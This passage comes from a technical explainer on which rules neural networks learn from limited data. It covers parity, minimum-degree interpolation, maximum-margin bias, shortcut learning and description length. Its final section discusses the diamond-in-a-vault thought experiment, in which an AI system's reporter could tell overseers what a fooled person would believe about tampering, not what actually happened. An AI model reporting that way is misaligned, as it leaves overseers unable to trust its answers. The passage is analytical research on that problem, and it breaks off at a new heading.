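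Even the compression score overstates how complex parity is. We can build parity's 128 answers by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending the opposite of everything written so far, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. The Lempel–Ziv method doesn't use this kind of pattern. It cuts the answers into 13 words, for a score of 91, about halfway between the scores of the constant rules and the most complex string in the random sample. A preference for low Lempel–Ziv scores is therefore not quite the same as a preference for short programs.

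The preprint has a smaller example that separates the two measures more clearly. It compares two rules on five inputs. With the inputs listed in binary order, the first rule's outputs repeat the pattern 0011 and the second's repeat 1001. These patterns are shifted copies of each other, and both rules have a Lempel–Ziv score of 20. The first rule copies the fourth input. The second outputs 1 when the fourth and fifth inputs agree, so it is the opposite of a two-input parity and has a sensitivity of 2. A standard network learned the first rule but did not generalise well on the second, which never appeared in 100 million random weight settings. There are over four billion rules on five inputs, so a network with no bias would probably have missed it too. The result shows that a low compression score does not guarantee a high prior, but it doesn't show that the network disfavours this rule compared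 with random choice.

The evidence of a bias against full parity on five inputs is stronger. After training on 16 of the 32 inputs, the standard network did worse than chance on the rest. But with seven inputs and 100 of the 128 examples, similar networks learned both parity and the rule that compares two inputs. The preprint suggests that the larger training set may be part of the reason. With enough examples from the whole range of inputs, the data can overcome the bias, as they can overcome a bad choice of programming language.

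### Why the activation function matters

Parity also shows how the parts of a network affect which rules it can express easily. Let *s* be the number of ones in a seven-bit input. As *s* goes from 0 to 7, parity alternates between 0 and 1, so a ReLU network can compute it from *s* by drawing a zigzag. Each ReLU unit can add one bend, and seven units are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \cdots + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-6).$$

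A network with a cosine activation function needs only one unit to compute the parity of *s*, because cos(π*s*) is 1 when *s* is even and −1 when it is odd. This makes parity much shorter to write in a cosine network.

Both versions need precise weights. If every weight on the inputs is 10 per cent too large, an input with six ones counts as 6.6. The zigzag then gives 0.6 instead of 0, which is above the threshold of one half, and the cosine has the wrong sign. Majority is still correct after the same error, because it compares *s* with 3.5, and three ones now count as 3.3 and four as 4.4. Rules that stay correct despite such errors occupy more of the space of weights, so random weights should produce them more often. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that disturbing a network's weights damages high frequencies first.

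The experiments confirm that the activation function affects the bias towards simple rules. Mingard and colleagues found that the spread of the initial weights hardly affected the prior of ReLU networks but could greatly weaken the bias of tanh networks. Extra layers weakened the preference for simple rules in tanh networks with large weights, but the preprint cites a proof that, in infinitely wide ReLU networks, they strengthen a related preference for rules that give nearly all inputs the same answer.

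A small change in design can also leave a network unable to represent some rules. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* considers two-layer ReLU networks without a bias term, the adjustable constant that each unit normally adds to its weighted sum. For inputs on a circle, these networks can't represent waves of frequency 3 or 5, though they can learn frequency 4. Adding the constant back lets them learn odd frequencies about as quickly as even ones. So the preference for low frequencies holds only for particular designs, and changing the design may change the preference.

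### Training on the 64 easiest inputs

Most of these measurements test a network on inputs from the same source as its training examples. To see what the biases would imply for harder inputs, suppose that people can reliably label a seven-bit input only if it has at most three ones. Of the 128 possible inputs, 64 qualify. Mingard and colleagues also used 64 training examples, but theirs were spread over the whole range of difficulty.

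If the trainer intends the network to learn majority, every easy label is 0, and the rule "always answer 0" fits them all. This rule is shorter than majority, has a sensitivity of zero and contains only the lowest frequency. All three simplicity biases therefore favour it over majority, although it is wrong on every hard instance.

If parity is the intended rule, the measures no longer agree. One competitor gives the parity for up to three ones and always answers 1 above that. Three is odd, so the answer doesn't change when a fourth one appears, and no rule that fits the easy labels has a lower average sensitivity:

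| Rule | Fits all easy labels | Average sensitivity | Errors on the 64 hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | yes | 7 | 0 |
| Parity up to three ones, then 1 | yes | 2.41 | 42 |

In an ordinary programming language, the second rule takes more bits to write because it needs an instruction to switch. A preference for short programs therefore favours parity, while a preference for low sensitivity favours the switching rule, which stops being correct exactly where the reliable labels stop. The usual argument that switching rules are disfavoured because they are more complex therefore depends on which kind of complexity the learner avoids.

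Addition involves a similar conflict. In 999,999 + 1, changing the final 1 to 0 changes every digit of the answer, from 1,000,000 to 0,999,999. Under a rule with only a one-column lookahead for carries, which Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B appear to use, changing one digit can affect at most two digits of the answer. But a preference for low average sensitivity is only a weak reason to expect a network to leave out long carries, because they add very little to that average. A change in the units digit can pass through *k* further columns only if the digits in each add up to nine, which happens about once in 10<sup>*k*</sup> random sums.

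## Which rule does gradient descent pick on inputs it never saw?

For a few simple models, we can calculate which consistent rule training will select. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs are the eight digits of two four-digit numbers, and the model should output the sum of the two numbers. The right weights are 1,000 for each thousands digit, 100 for each hundreds digit, and so on. The training data includes only numbers up to 999, so both thousands digits are always 0 during training.

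With squared loss, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the weight's input. The thousands digits are always 0 in training, so their weights never change. If all the weights start at zero, the model learns 100, 10 and 1 for the other digits and keeps 0 for the thousands. It gets every training sum right, including 999 + 999, but for 4,210 + 3,105 it gives 315.

Any other weights for the thousands digits would have fitted the training data equally well, and nothing in the loss favours zero. The weights stayed at zero because they started there and no example moved them. More generally, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, when many sets of weights fit, gradient descent on the squared loss from a start at zero reaches the set with the smallest sum of squares. Researchers call a preference like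 this, which comes from the training procedure rather than from the loss, an implicit bias.

### The cut-off halfway between the easy cases

A linear model can also classify inputs as yes or no, with a positive total meaning yes and a negative total meaning no. The usual training loss is then the logistic loss, log(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>), where *u* is the total if the label is yes and minus the total if the label is no.

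Suppose a score from 0 to 10 summarises the quality of an essay. People agree that essays scoring 1 or less fail and that those scoring 7 or more pass, but they don't label any in between. A model with a weight for the score and a constant can fit these labels with any cut-off between 1 and 7, but gradient descent ends up at 4.

Once every training essay is on the right side of the cut-off, *u* is positive for all of them, but the loss is still above zero. Larger weights lower the loss further, so gradient descent keeps increasing them. Each essay pulls on the weights with a force of about *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>, so an essay with a *u* of 5 pulls 2.7 times as hard as one with a *u* of 6. When the weights are ten times as large, the values of *u* are 50 and 60, and the first essay pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the essays closest to the cut-off, here those scoring 1 and 7, have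 any influence. If the cut-off is nearer to one of them, that essay pulls harder and moves the cut-off away, until it settles halfway between them.

Soudry and colleagues prove this for any data that a linear model can separate. After *t* steps, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that } u \ge 1 \text{ for every example},$$

where ρ(*t*) grows too slowly to affect the final direction. The vector *ŵ* is the maximum-margin classifier, the one that keeps the nearest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. For the essays, *ŵ* has a weight of 1/3 and a constant of −4/3, so a score of 7 gives 1 and a score of 1 gives −1.

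Adding a million more essays that score 9 would not change the model's final cut-off. The model grades all the hard essays correctly if the intended cut-off is 4, but if it is 6, the model wrongly passes every essay scoring between 4 and 6.

The weights approach this direction very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/*t*, but the error in the direction usually falls only as 1/log *t*. Halving that error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. If training stops when the loss looks negligible, the learned rule may still be some way from the predicted one.

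The prediction also depends on the training procedure and the loss. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the maximum-margin result to linear networks of any depth for a large family of losses that fall off faster than any power of *u*. The result fails for losses that fall off more slowly.

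### The fit of lowest degree

These models can express only linear rules. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) study more flexible models in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Each input is a string of 1s and −1s. The training data covers all of one part of the input space and none of the rest.

When the values are 1 and −1, parities are products of values, such as *x*₁ or *x*₁*x*₃, and any function is a weighted sum of these products plus a constant. The degree of a product is the number of values in it, which equals its frequency.

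Many functions fit the training data exactly. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights on products of the highest degree. Ties are broken by comparing the same sum at the next-highest degree, and so on, which always leaves exactly one function. For example, if the target is *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₁ is always 1 in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is *x*₂.

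To see what this means for easy and hard instances, suppose the target is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and people can label only inputs with at most one −1. There are four of these. Changing *x*₁ from 1 to −1 lowers the label by 2, so a function of degree 1 must give *x*₁ a weight of 1, and the same goes for *x*₂ and *x*₃. When all three values are 1, they add up to 3 but the label is 1, so the constant must be −2. The only fit of degree 1 is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2:

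| Number of −1s | Inputs of this kind | In training? | *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | no | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | no | −1 | −5 |

The simpler rule gives the exact answer on all four easy instances but the wrong sign on every input with two −1s. With three −1s, its output has the right sign but is far too large in magnitude.

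Longer products are worse. For a product of *k* values and training inputs with at most *r* values of −1, Abbe and colleagues prove that the squared test error of the minimum-degree interpolator is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{k-1}{r}.$$

With 15 values and at most six −1s, that is about nine million. A rule that always answers 0 has a squared error of 1.

Now suppose the intended rule is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, the number of 1s minus the number of −1s. It has degree 1, and only one function of degree 1 fits the four easy instances, so the same bias selects the intended rule and gets every hard instance right. More generally, if training covers every input with up to *r* values of −1, only one function of degree *r* or less fits, so the bias selects the intended rule whenever that rule has degree at most *r*.

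Another of the paper's examples is a majority vote among three people, where voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3).$$

When voters 1 and 2 both vote no, its sign matches voter 3's vote, so a yes from voter 3 outweighs the two noes.

### Why low degree is cheap

Abbe and colleagues prove their main result for random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random initial values. Training changes only the output weights. As in the addition example, gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

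High-degree products appear only weakly in the hidden units. With *d* inputs, a product of degree *k* typically has a squared weight of about 1/*d<sup>k</sup>* in a hidden unit, so the squares of the output weights must add up to about *d<sup>k</sup>* to produce it at full strength. Suppose our three values are among 100 inputs and the other 97 are irrelevant. Ignoring constant factors, this total is 100³, or a million, for *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, and 4 + 3 × 100, or 304, for *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2. Gradient descent picks the rule with the smaller total. The theorem covers the limit of very many hidden units and very many irrelevant inputs, and it requires an activation function that lets the hidden units express every relevant degree strongly enough.

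The paper also proves a version for two kinds of linear network, but only when training keeps one input fixed at 1 and the initial weights are small. The network then learns to ignore the fixed input.

For transformers, the paper has experiments but no proof. Transformers trained on three functions of 15 values, ten times each, learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, proves that transformers generalise well on low-degree targets, but only for an idealised learner that finds weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. Because the proof is about low-degree targets, it doesn't establish what a transformer does when a low-degree rule competes with the intended one.

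### Where the prediction fails

The preference weakens when few of the inputs are irrelevant. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on a product of four values, one of which was always 1. With no other inputs, it almost recovered the full product. When they added a few irrelevant inputs, it mostly learned the product of the three values that varied.

Ordinary multilayer networks learned a mixture of the lowest-degree fit and the target, and large learning rates can shift the mixture towards the target. Random features models with ReLU activations don't reliably learn a degree-3 fit over a degree-4 one, because ReLU units only weakly express odd degrees above 1.

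The type of attention matters too. The transformers in the main experiments read the whole input at once, whereas GPT-style language models use causal attention, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions. A transformer with causal attention and no separate information about position, trained on *x*₀*x*₁ with *x*₀ fixed at 1, learned 0.45*x*₁ + 0.55*x*₀*x*₁ on average. When *x*₀ is −1, this equals −0.1*x*₁, which has the right sign but a tenth of the right size. Adding position information reduced the coefficient of *x*₀*x*₁ from 0.55 to 0.17. For most other placements of the two values, this coefficient was close to zero with or without position information.

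With more than two possible values per input, a transformer can choose a different rule altogether. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, used the target *x*₁*x*₂ with values of −1, 0 and 1, and at least one of the two was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. The transformer settled very close to

$$\frac{x_1x_2 + x_1^2x_2^2 + x_1 + x_2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2}{2},$$

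which has degree 4. On these inputs, however, this polynomial always equals the smaller of the two numbers. That is a very simple rule in words, so the transformer may well have followed a preference for simplicity that degree doesn't measure. At a learning rate ten times lower, its weights had still not settled after six million steps.

### Building in part of the answer

Which rule has the lowest degree depends on the design of the network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, prove that different designs minimise degree over different building blocks. Suppose the target is 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and *x*₂ is always 1 in training. If the building blocks are the two values themselves, the model learns 4*x*₁ + 3 and ignores *x*₂. If the network receives only the combination *z* = 0.8*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂, the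 target is 5*z*. The training data are enough to find this, and the model is then also right when *x*₂ is −1. (The paper's own version of the example also supplies a second combination, 0.6*x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂, but by its definition of degree, 4*x*₁ + 3 would then win again.)

They also analyse a simplified form of attention that depends only on position. If each position has its own parameters, the parameters for positions beyond the training length contribute nothing, so the model fails on any target that needs them. If the parameters depend on the distance between two positions, what the model learns on short inputs can carry over to long ones. It does so exactly when every distance the target uses also occurs in training. For example, training on inputs of length five is enough for a rule that looks three places back, but not for one that looks seven places back.

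In *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a standard transformer was trained to compute the product of two values from three of the four combinations. It got every training input right but every unseen input wrong. When the researchers added an adjustable attention mask that initially favoured interaction between the two relevant values, accuracy on unseen inputs rose from 0 to 100 per cent. When they instead built the same pattern into the initial attention weights, accuracy stayed at 0 because training erased the pattern.

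A trainer can also add a preference to the loss. For a target that stays the same when the inputs rotate, Abbe and colleagues penalised the transformer whenever shuffling an input changed the transformer's output. This reduced the error on unseen inputs from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty needs no labels, so a trainer can also apply it to hard inputs.

All these methods require the trainer to know something about the intended rule on hard instances. For addition, we know that every column works the same way. It is much less clear what a trainer could build in for a task such as judging whether an experiment bears on the safety of an AI system.

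A few hard examples can have the same effect without this knowledge, but they need trustworthy labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that training only on three-digit sums may lead a model to ignore any further digits, as in the linear model above, while a few five-digit examples force it to use them.

### Straight lines outside the data

For continuous inputs, the theory instead predicts that the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer eventually follows a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. This happens because each unit can bend the output at most once along that direction.

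This alone doesn't tell us where the straight line begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that in very wide networks of this kind, trained with squared loss, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks at a rate of one over the distance from the origin. In their experiments, which included deeper networks, the output became almost perfectly straight just outside the range of the training data.

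These networks therefore extrapolate most curved functions badly. If a network learned *x*² between −1 and 1 and then continued in a straight line with the curve's slope at 1, it would give 19 at *x* = 10 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

Linear targets are easier to extrapolate, but success is still not guaranteed. The proof requires training data in every direction from the origin. When one input was constant in training, errors outside the training range were much larger. As in the addition example, the data contained no information about the effect of changing that input.

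A network can extrapolate a curved function if its design already contains the right kind of curve. A two-layer network with a quadratic activation function extrapolated quadratic targets well, but a four-layer one did not. Xu and colleagues also studied shortest paths through a graph, where each step adds distances and then takes the smallest total. Networks with the minimum built in only had to learn the addition, and they worked on graphs larger than any in training.

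Many current networks use smooth activation functions, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the result doesn't automatically extend to them. One of these functions, GELU, flattens to zero on one side and approaches a straight line on the other, but the output of the GELU network that the paper measured kept growing in both directions.

### How far is this from a language model?

We can make these predictions only if we know the starting weights, the training procedure and the unseen inputs, and the predictions are exact only for models much simpler than a language model. Most of the proofs cover training that starts from zero or small random weights, while fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained ones.

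In the linear addition model, training on three-digit sums leaves the thousands weights where pretraining set them. If pretraining set them to 1,000, the model would correctly answer 7,315 to 4,210 + 3,105. If it set them to 900, the model would answer 6,615, and further training on three-digit sums would not correct the error. A language model uses many of the same weights for easy and hard questions, so training on easy sums can make its answers to hard ones better or worse, and no theorem in this work predicts which.

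## When is the simplest rule a shortcut?

When no theorem predicts which rule a network will learn, researchers can build training data that fits two known rules, then test which one the network follows. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) did this on a large scale in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Their motivating example is telling swans from bears. A rule based only on colour classifies nearly every photograph correctly but mistakes polar bears for swans. Using the animal's shape instead avoids that mistake but requires a more complicated boundary between the classes.

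One way to measure a rule's complexity is to count the straight pieces its boundary needs. In one synthetic dataset, each example had one simple feature and 49 "five-slab" features, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict every label. The simple feature was at least 0.1 for every "yes" example and at most −0.1 for every "no", so a rule using it needs only one cut-off. In a five-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so a rule needs four cut-offs.

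Shah and colleagues shuffled features to find out which ones a trained network used. They replaced a feature's value in each test example with its value from another random example, and left the other features alone. This lowers the network's accuracy only if the network depends on that feature.

Shuffling the simple feature left the networks no better than guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once didn't change their accuracy or confidence. This was true of three types of network, and one type still ignored the complex features when there were 249. The networks could have learned the complex features, because they reached 100 per cent accuracy from the same number of examples when the researchers removed the simple one.

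The result was the same for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them got 95.4 per cent right when trained on the vehicles alone. The digit rule is a shortcut if the trainer wanted a vehicle classifier, but with the same data and the same bias it is the intended rule if the trainer wanted a digit classifier.

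The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature carried no information about a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it could get only 95 per cent right, while each complex feature could get 100 per cent. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. They got more than 98 per cent of their training examples right, so they must have memorised many of those the simple rule got wrong. This may partly explain the preference, since memorisation leaves little training error to push a network towards a better rule.

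Whether a cue is simple also depends on the network. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a task in which even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. An ordinary multilayer network learns to use the patch's position. A network that processes each part of the image separately and combines the results without regard to position can't tell the two corners apart, so the patch does no harm. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found that when two image features predict the label equally well, networks typically favour the one a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network.

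### Proofs for small networks

Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer relies on the simple feature in one small dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended this to a broad family of datasets. In each dataset, exactly one feature separates the classes with a single cut-off, at least one other separates them with a more complicated boundary, and the features are independent of each other within each class. If the network is extremely wide, training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the feature with the single cut-off, however many others there are.

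Training here maximises the network's smallest correct output relative to the size of its weights, and the single cut-off gives the largest margin of this kind. A rule that combined all the features would keep the training examples further from its boundary, but that distance is the margin maximised in linear models, so the two results don't conflict.

Morwani and colleagues also trained a small network to classify photographs, using 2,048 numbers that a pretrained network had computed from each one. On one two-class task, the small network depended almost entirely on a single weighted sum of those numbers. When they combined that sum from one photograph with the remaining information from another, the network's answer matched the first photograph's label 90 per cent of the time and the second's about half the time, which is chance. A new network trained without that sum still classified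 the photographs accurately, so the first network had left useful information unused. This doesn't show that it used a shortcut, because the sum might summarise the object itself.

These proofs apply only to classes that a single straight boundary can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that requirement for networks that start from very small weights. They prove that the units that matter line up early in training along a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. Their example has four clusters of points, labelled "yes" on the left and right and "no" at the top and bottom, so no straight line can separate the two classes. If a network with four units ends up using only the four directions it found early in training, then a large network does too. They tested that condition by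 experiment but did not prove it.

They also trained a larger network on digits stacked with photographs from ten classes, then paired the digits and photographs at random. A linear classifier using the network's final features identified the photograph's class at most about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for a network trained on photographs alone. Training longer on the same data did not help.

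### How much data does it take to leave a shortcut?

Most real shortcuts fail on some training examples. Marty and colleagues predict when a network will abandon a shortcut by treating the network as a learner that minimises the length of a two-part code, the bits that encode the rule plus the bits that encode the labels.

Let *L*<sub>short</sub> and *L*<sub>complex</sub> be the lengths of the shortcut and the complex rule, and let ℓ<sub>short</sub> and ℓ<sub>complex</sub> be the average number of bits that each label costs under them. After *N* examples, the expected totals are *L*<sub>short</sub> + *N*ℓ<sub>short</sub> and *L*<sub>complex</sub> + *N*ℓ<sub>complex</sub>. They are equal when

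$$N = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{short}}}{\ell_{\text{short}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

The numerator is the number of extra bits in the complex rule, and the denominator is the number of bits it saves per example. The shortcut has the smaller total only when the number of examples is below this ratio.

Suppose the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.04 bits per example. The learner then switches to the complex rule at 2,000/0.04 = 50,000 examples. If the complex rule is always right, a saving of 0.04 bits per example means the shortcut is wrong about once in 230 examples. On a training set of 10,000, the shortcut would get about 43 examples wrong, but its total description length would still be 1,600 bits shorter.

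The formula suggests a second explanation for why the networks stuck with a less accurate feature. In that dataset, the complex features save 0.1 bits per example over the simple one, so the learner needs ten examples for every extra bit in the complex rule. With the simple feature gone, the complex rule saves one bit per example compared with guessing. A training set can therefore be large enough to teach the complex rule when the simple feature is absent, but too small to make the learner prefer it when both are present. Shah and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so we can't tell whether this happened.

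### Measuring a rule by how fast a network learns it

To use the formula, we need the length of a rule as a network represents it. Storing the weights directly takes far more bits than necessary. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, note that a million weights at 32 bits each take about 200 times as many bits as a plain list of the labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

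Blier and Ollivier's alternative, prequential coding, sends the labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, and they agree on an untrained network and a training procedure. The sender encodes the first block of labels using the untrained network's predictions. The receiver decodes them, and both sides train the same network on that block. The sender then uses the trained network's predictions to encode the next block, and the process repeats until all the labels are sent. By the end, the receiver can train the final network too. Blier and Ollivier needed 4,100 bits to encode the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, compared with 199,000 for a plain list.

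This total covers both the rule and the labels. To estimate the rule's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost under the final network. Suppose the final network needs 0.05 bits per label:

| Examples | Bits per label when sent | Excess per label | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 95 |
| Next 900 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 405 |
| Next 9,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 450 |

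The estimated length of the rule is 950 bits. By this measure, a rule is longer if the network needs more examples to learn it. The measure therefore depends on the network and its training procedure, not on a programming language such as Python. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model learns a rule from examples in its context, the usual loss for predicting the next token is also a prequential code.

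The subtraction is only an estimate, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls useful but not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the code describes only labels, not weights. They prove that, for networks that fit nearly all their training labels, the expected excess is an upper limit on one kind of description length for the trained weights. But a rule with a lower upper limit isn't necessarily shorter.

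### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. Each image could contain three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark in the last column of pixels.

In the first scenario, shape always gave the right label, while colour agreed with it only 75 per cent of the time. The colour rule is short but loses 0.81 bits per example. As the theory predicts, networks used colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more.

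In the second scenario, the researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 85 per cent of the time. The images came from two equally common environments with opposite colour codes, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each watermark identified the environment, however, so a network that memorised all 100 watermarks could combine them with colour to get every label right, including the flipped ones. As predicted, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks with more data.

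For each clue, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that clue carried information, and used the learning curves to estimate the rule's length. They predicted the switching point from these lengths and the bits per label. They then trained new networks on the full data and found the training set size at which shuffling one clue began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. Noisier colours made networks leave the shortcut sooner, and more watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly finds that a shortcut is easier to learn when it agrees with the label more often.

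These were small networks on a simple task, because each point on a learning curve requires training another network from scratch. The theory also predicts sudden switches between rules that use separate clues, but the networks changed gradually and seemed to mix clues near the switching point. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often have many partly reliable clues that are hard to separate. To use the method, a trainer would also have to think of the shortcut first and then isolate it.

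### When every example is easy

If the shortcut and the intended rule both fit every easy instance, the intended rule has no advantage in fit to offset its extra complexity, so no number of easy examples will cause a switch to it.

A few examples on which the shortcut fails make the number finite. The table assumes that the intended rule takes 2,000 extra bits and is always right:

| Share of examples on which the shortcut fails | Bits saved per example | Examples needed to switch | Failures among them |
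|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no number is enough | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 1,360,000 | 136 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 | 175,000 | 175 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 24,800 | 248 |

The number of examples needed varies more than fiftyfold, but the number of failures stays between about 140 and 250. If the intended rule were only 20 bits longer, one to three failures would be enough.

These examples can be easy for people. The colour shortcut fails on a polar bear, but anyone can label one. A trainer who suspects a particular shortcut can therefore look for easy examples where it fails. This doesn't work if the shortcut fails only on examples people can't label.

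Adding hard examples also doesn't guarantee that a network learns them as well as it could. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained one network on equal numbers of examples from an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and a harder one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The accuracy gap between the tasks was larger than when they trained a separate network on each.

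The shortcut isn't always the shorter rule. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured description lengths in GPT-2 and found that, in its toxicity tasks, the spurious feature took between 0.29 and 3.42 times as many bits as the intended one. When the intended rule is shorter, a simplicity prior favours it, and no amount of easy data makes the learner switch to the shortcut.

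Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the robust rule, because a pretrained model has already learned some of the structure that the rule needs. If pretraining cut the rule's extra length from 2,000 bits to 200, the switch in the earlier example would come at 5,000 examples instead of 50,000. With only easy data, that cut would change nothing, because pretraining has to make the robust rule shorter than the shortcut, and it may shorten the shortcut too. Marty and colleagues did not test the effect of pretraining, since all their networks started from random weights. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that pretraining a model to fill in hidden words can reduce its reliance on a spurious feature, if what the model learned in pretraining is easy to use. It acknowledges that theory alone can't prove that a network will use what it learned.

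### When more data makes things worse

In the watermark scenario, more data led networks away from the rule that would have carried over to new environments. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep networks from replacing a simple, robust rule with a more complex one that fits better.

Correct easy labels give the same protection however much data there is. The watermark rule could overtake the shape rule only because the shape rule got 15 per cent of the labels wrong. If the intended rule gives the right label on every easy instance, no bits are needed to encode its errors, so a longer rule cannot shorten the total description.

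This protection disappears when the labels contain predictable mistakes, because a rule that reproduces the mistakes then saves bits, just as the intended rule does when a shortcut fails. If 1 label in 100 is wrong in a predictable way, about 24,800 examples are enough for these savings to offset a 2,000-bit description of the labeller's mistakes.

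## Is a model of human answers simpler than the truth?

If a labeller makes predictable mistakes, a learner can fit the labels better by modelling the labeller. But training could produce a model of the labeller even if every label were correct. Christiano and colleagues study this possibility with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault.

### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards the diamond by operating locks, traps and other devices in combinations too complicated for its owners to follow. The owners watch the vault through a camera. The system contains a network, the predictor, that takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts the video the camera would record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

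This search could find actions that let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a recording of it. The predicted video would look perfect. But to predict it, the predictor would probably have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, and the problem is to get that information out.

The baseline strategy is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply training answers only for scenes they fully understand. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so any tampering would be obvious. The trainer hopes the reporter will also answer correctly when tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

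Two reporters would fit such training data. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each point in space, while people describe the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. The translator finds the diamond's location and checks which description fits. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

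| Scene | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | diamond | yes | yes |
| Clumsy theft | thief, then an empty stand | no | no |
| Theft behind a faked picture | diamond | no | yes |

People can label the first two scenes, and both reporters answer correctly there, so they have the same training loss. If training produces the human simulator, consulting it before choosing actions does not protect against tampering that would fool a person, because it gives the answer that the fooled person would give.

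One way to get harder labels is to have an operator tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the operator's label wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

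AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent may discover some facts with less computation than any process people can follow. The predictor could therefore still use facts that people and their assistants haven't learned. This means the human simulator can be a model of the best-informed people available, and the threshold at which it makes errors moves as those people learn more.

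### Penalties on how a reporter works

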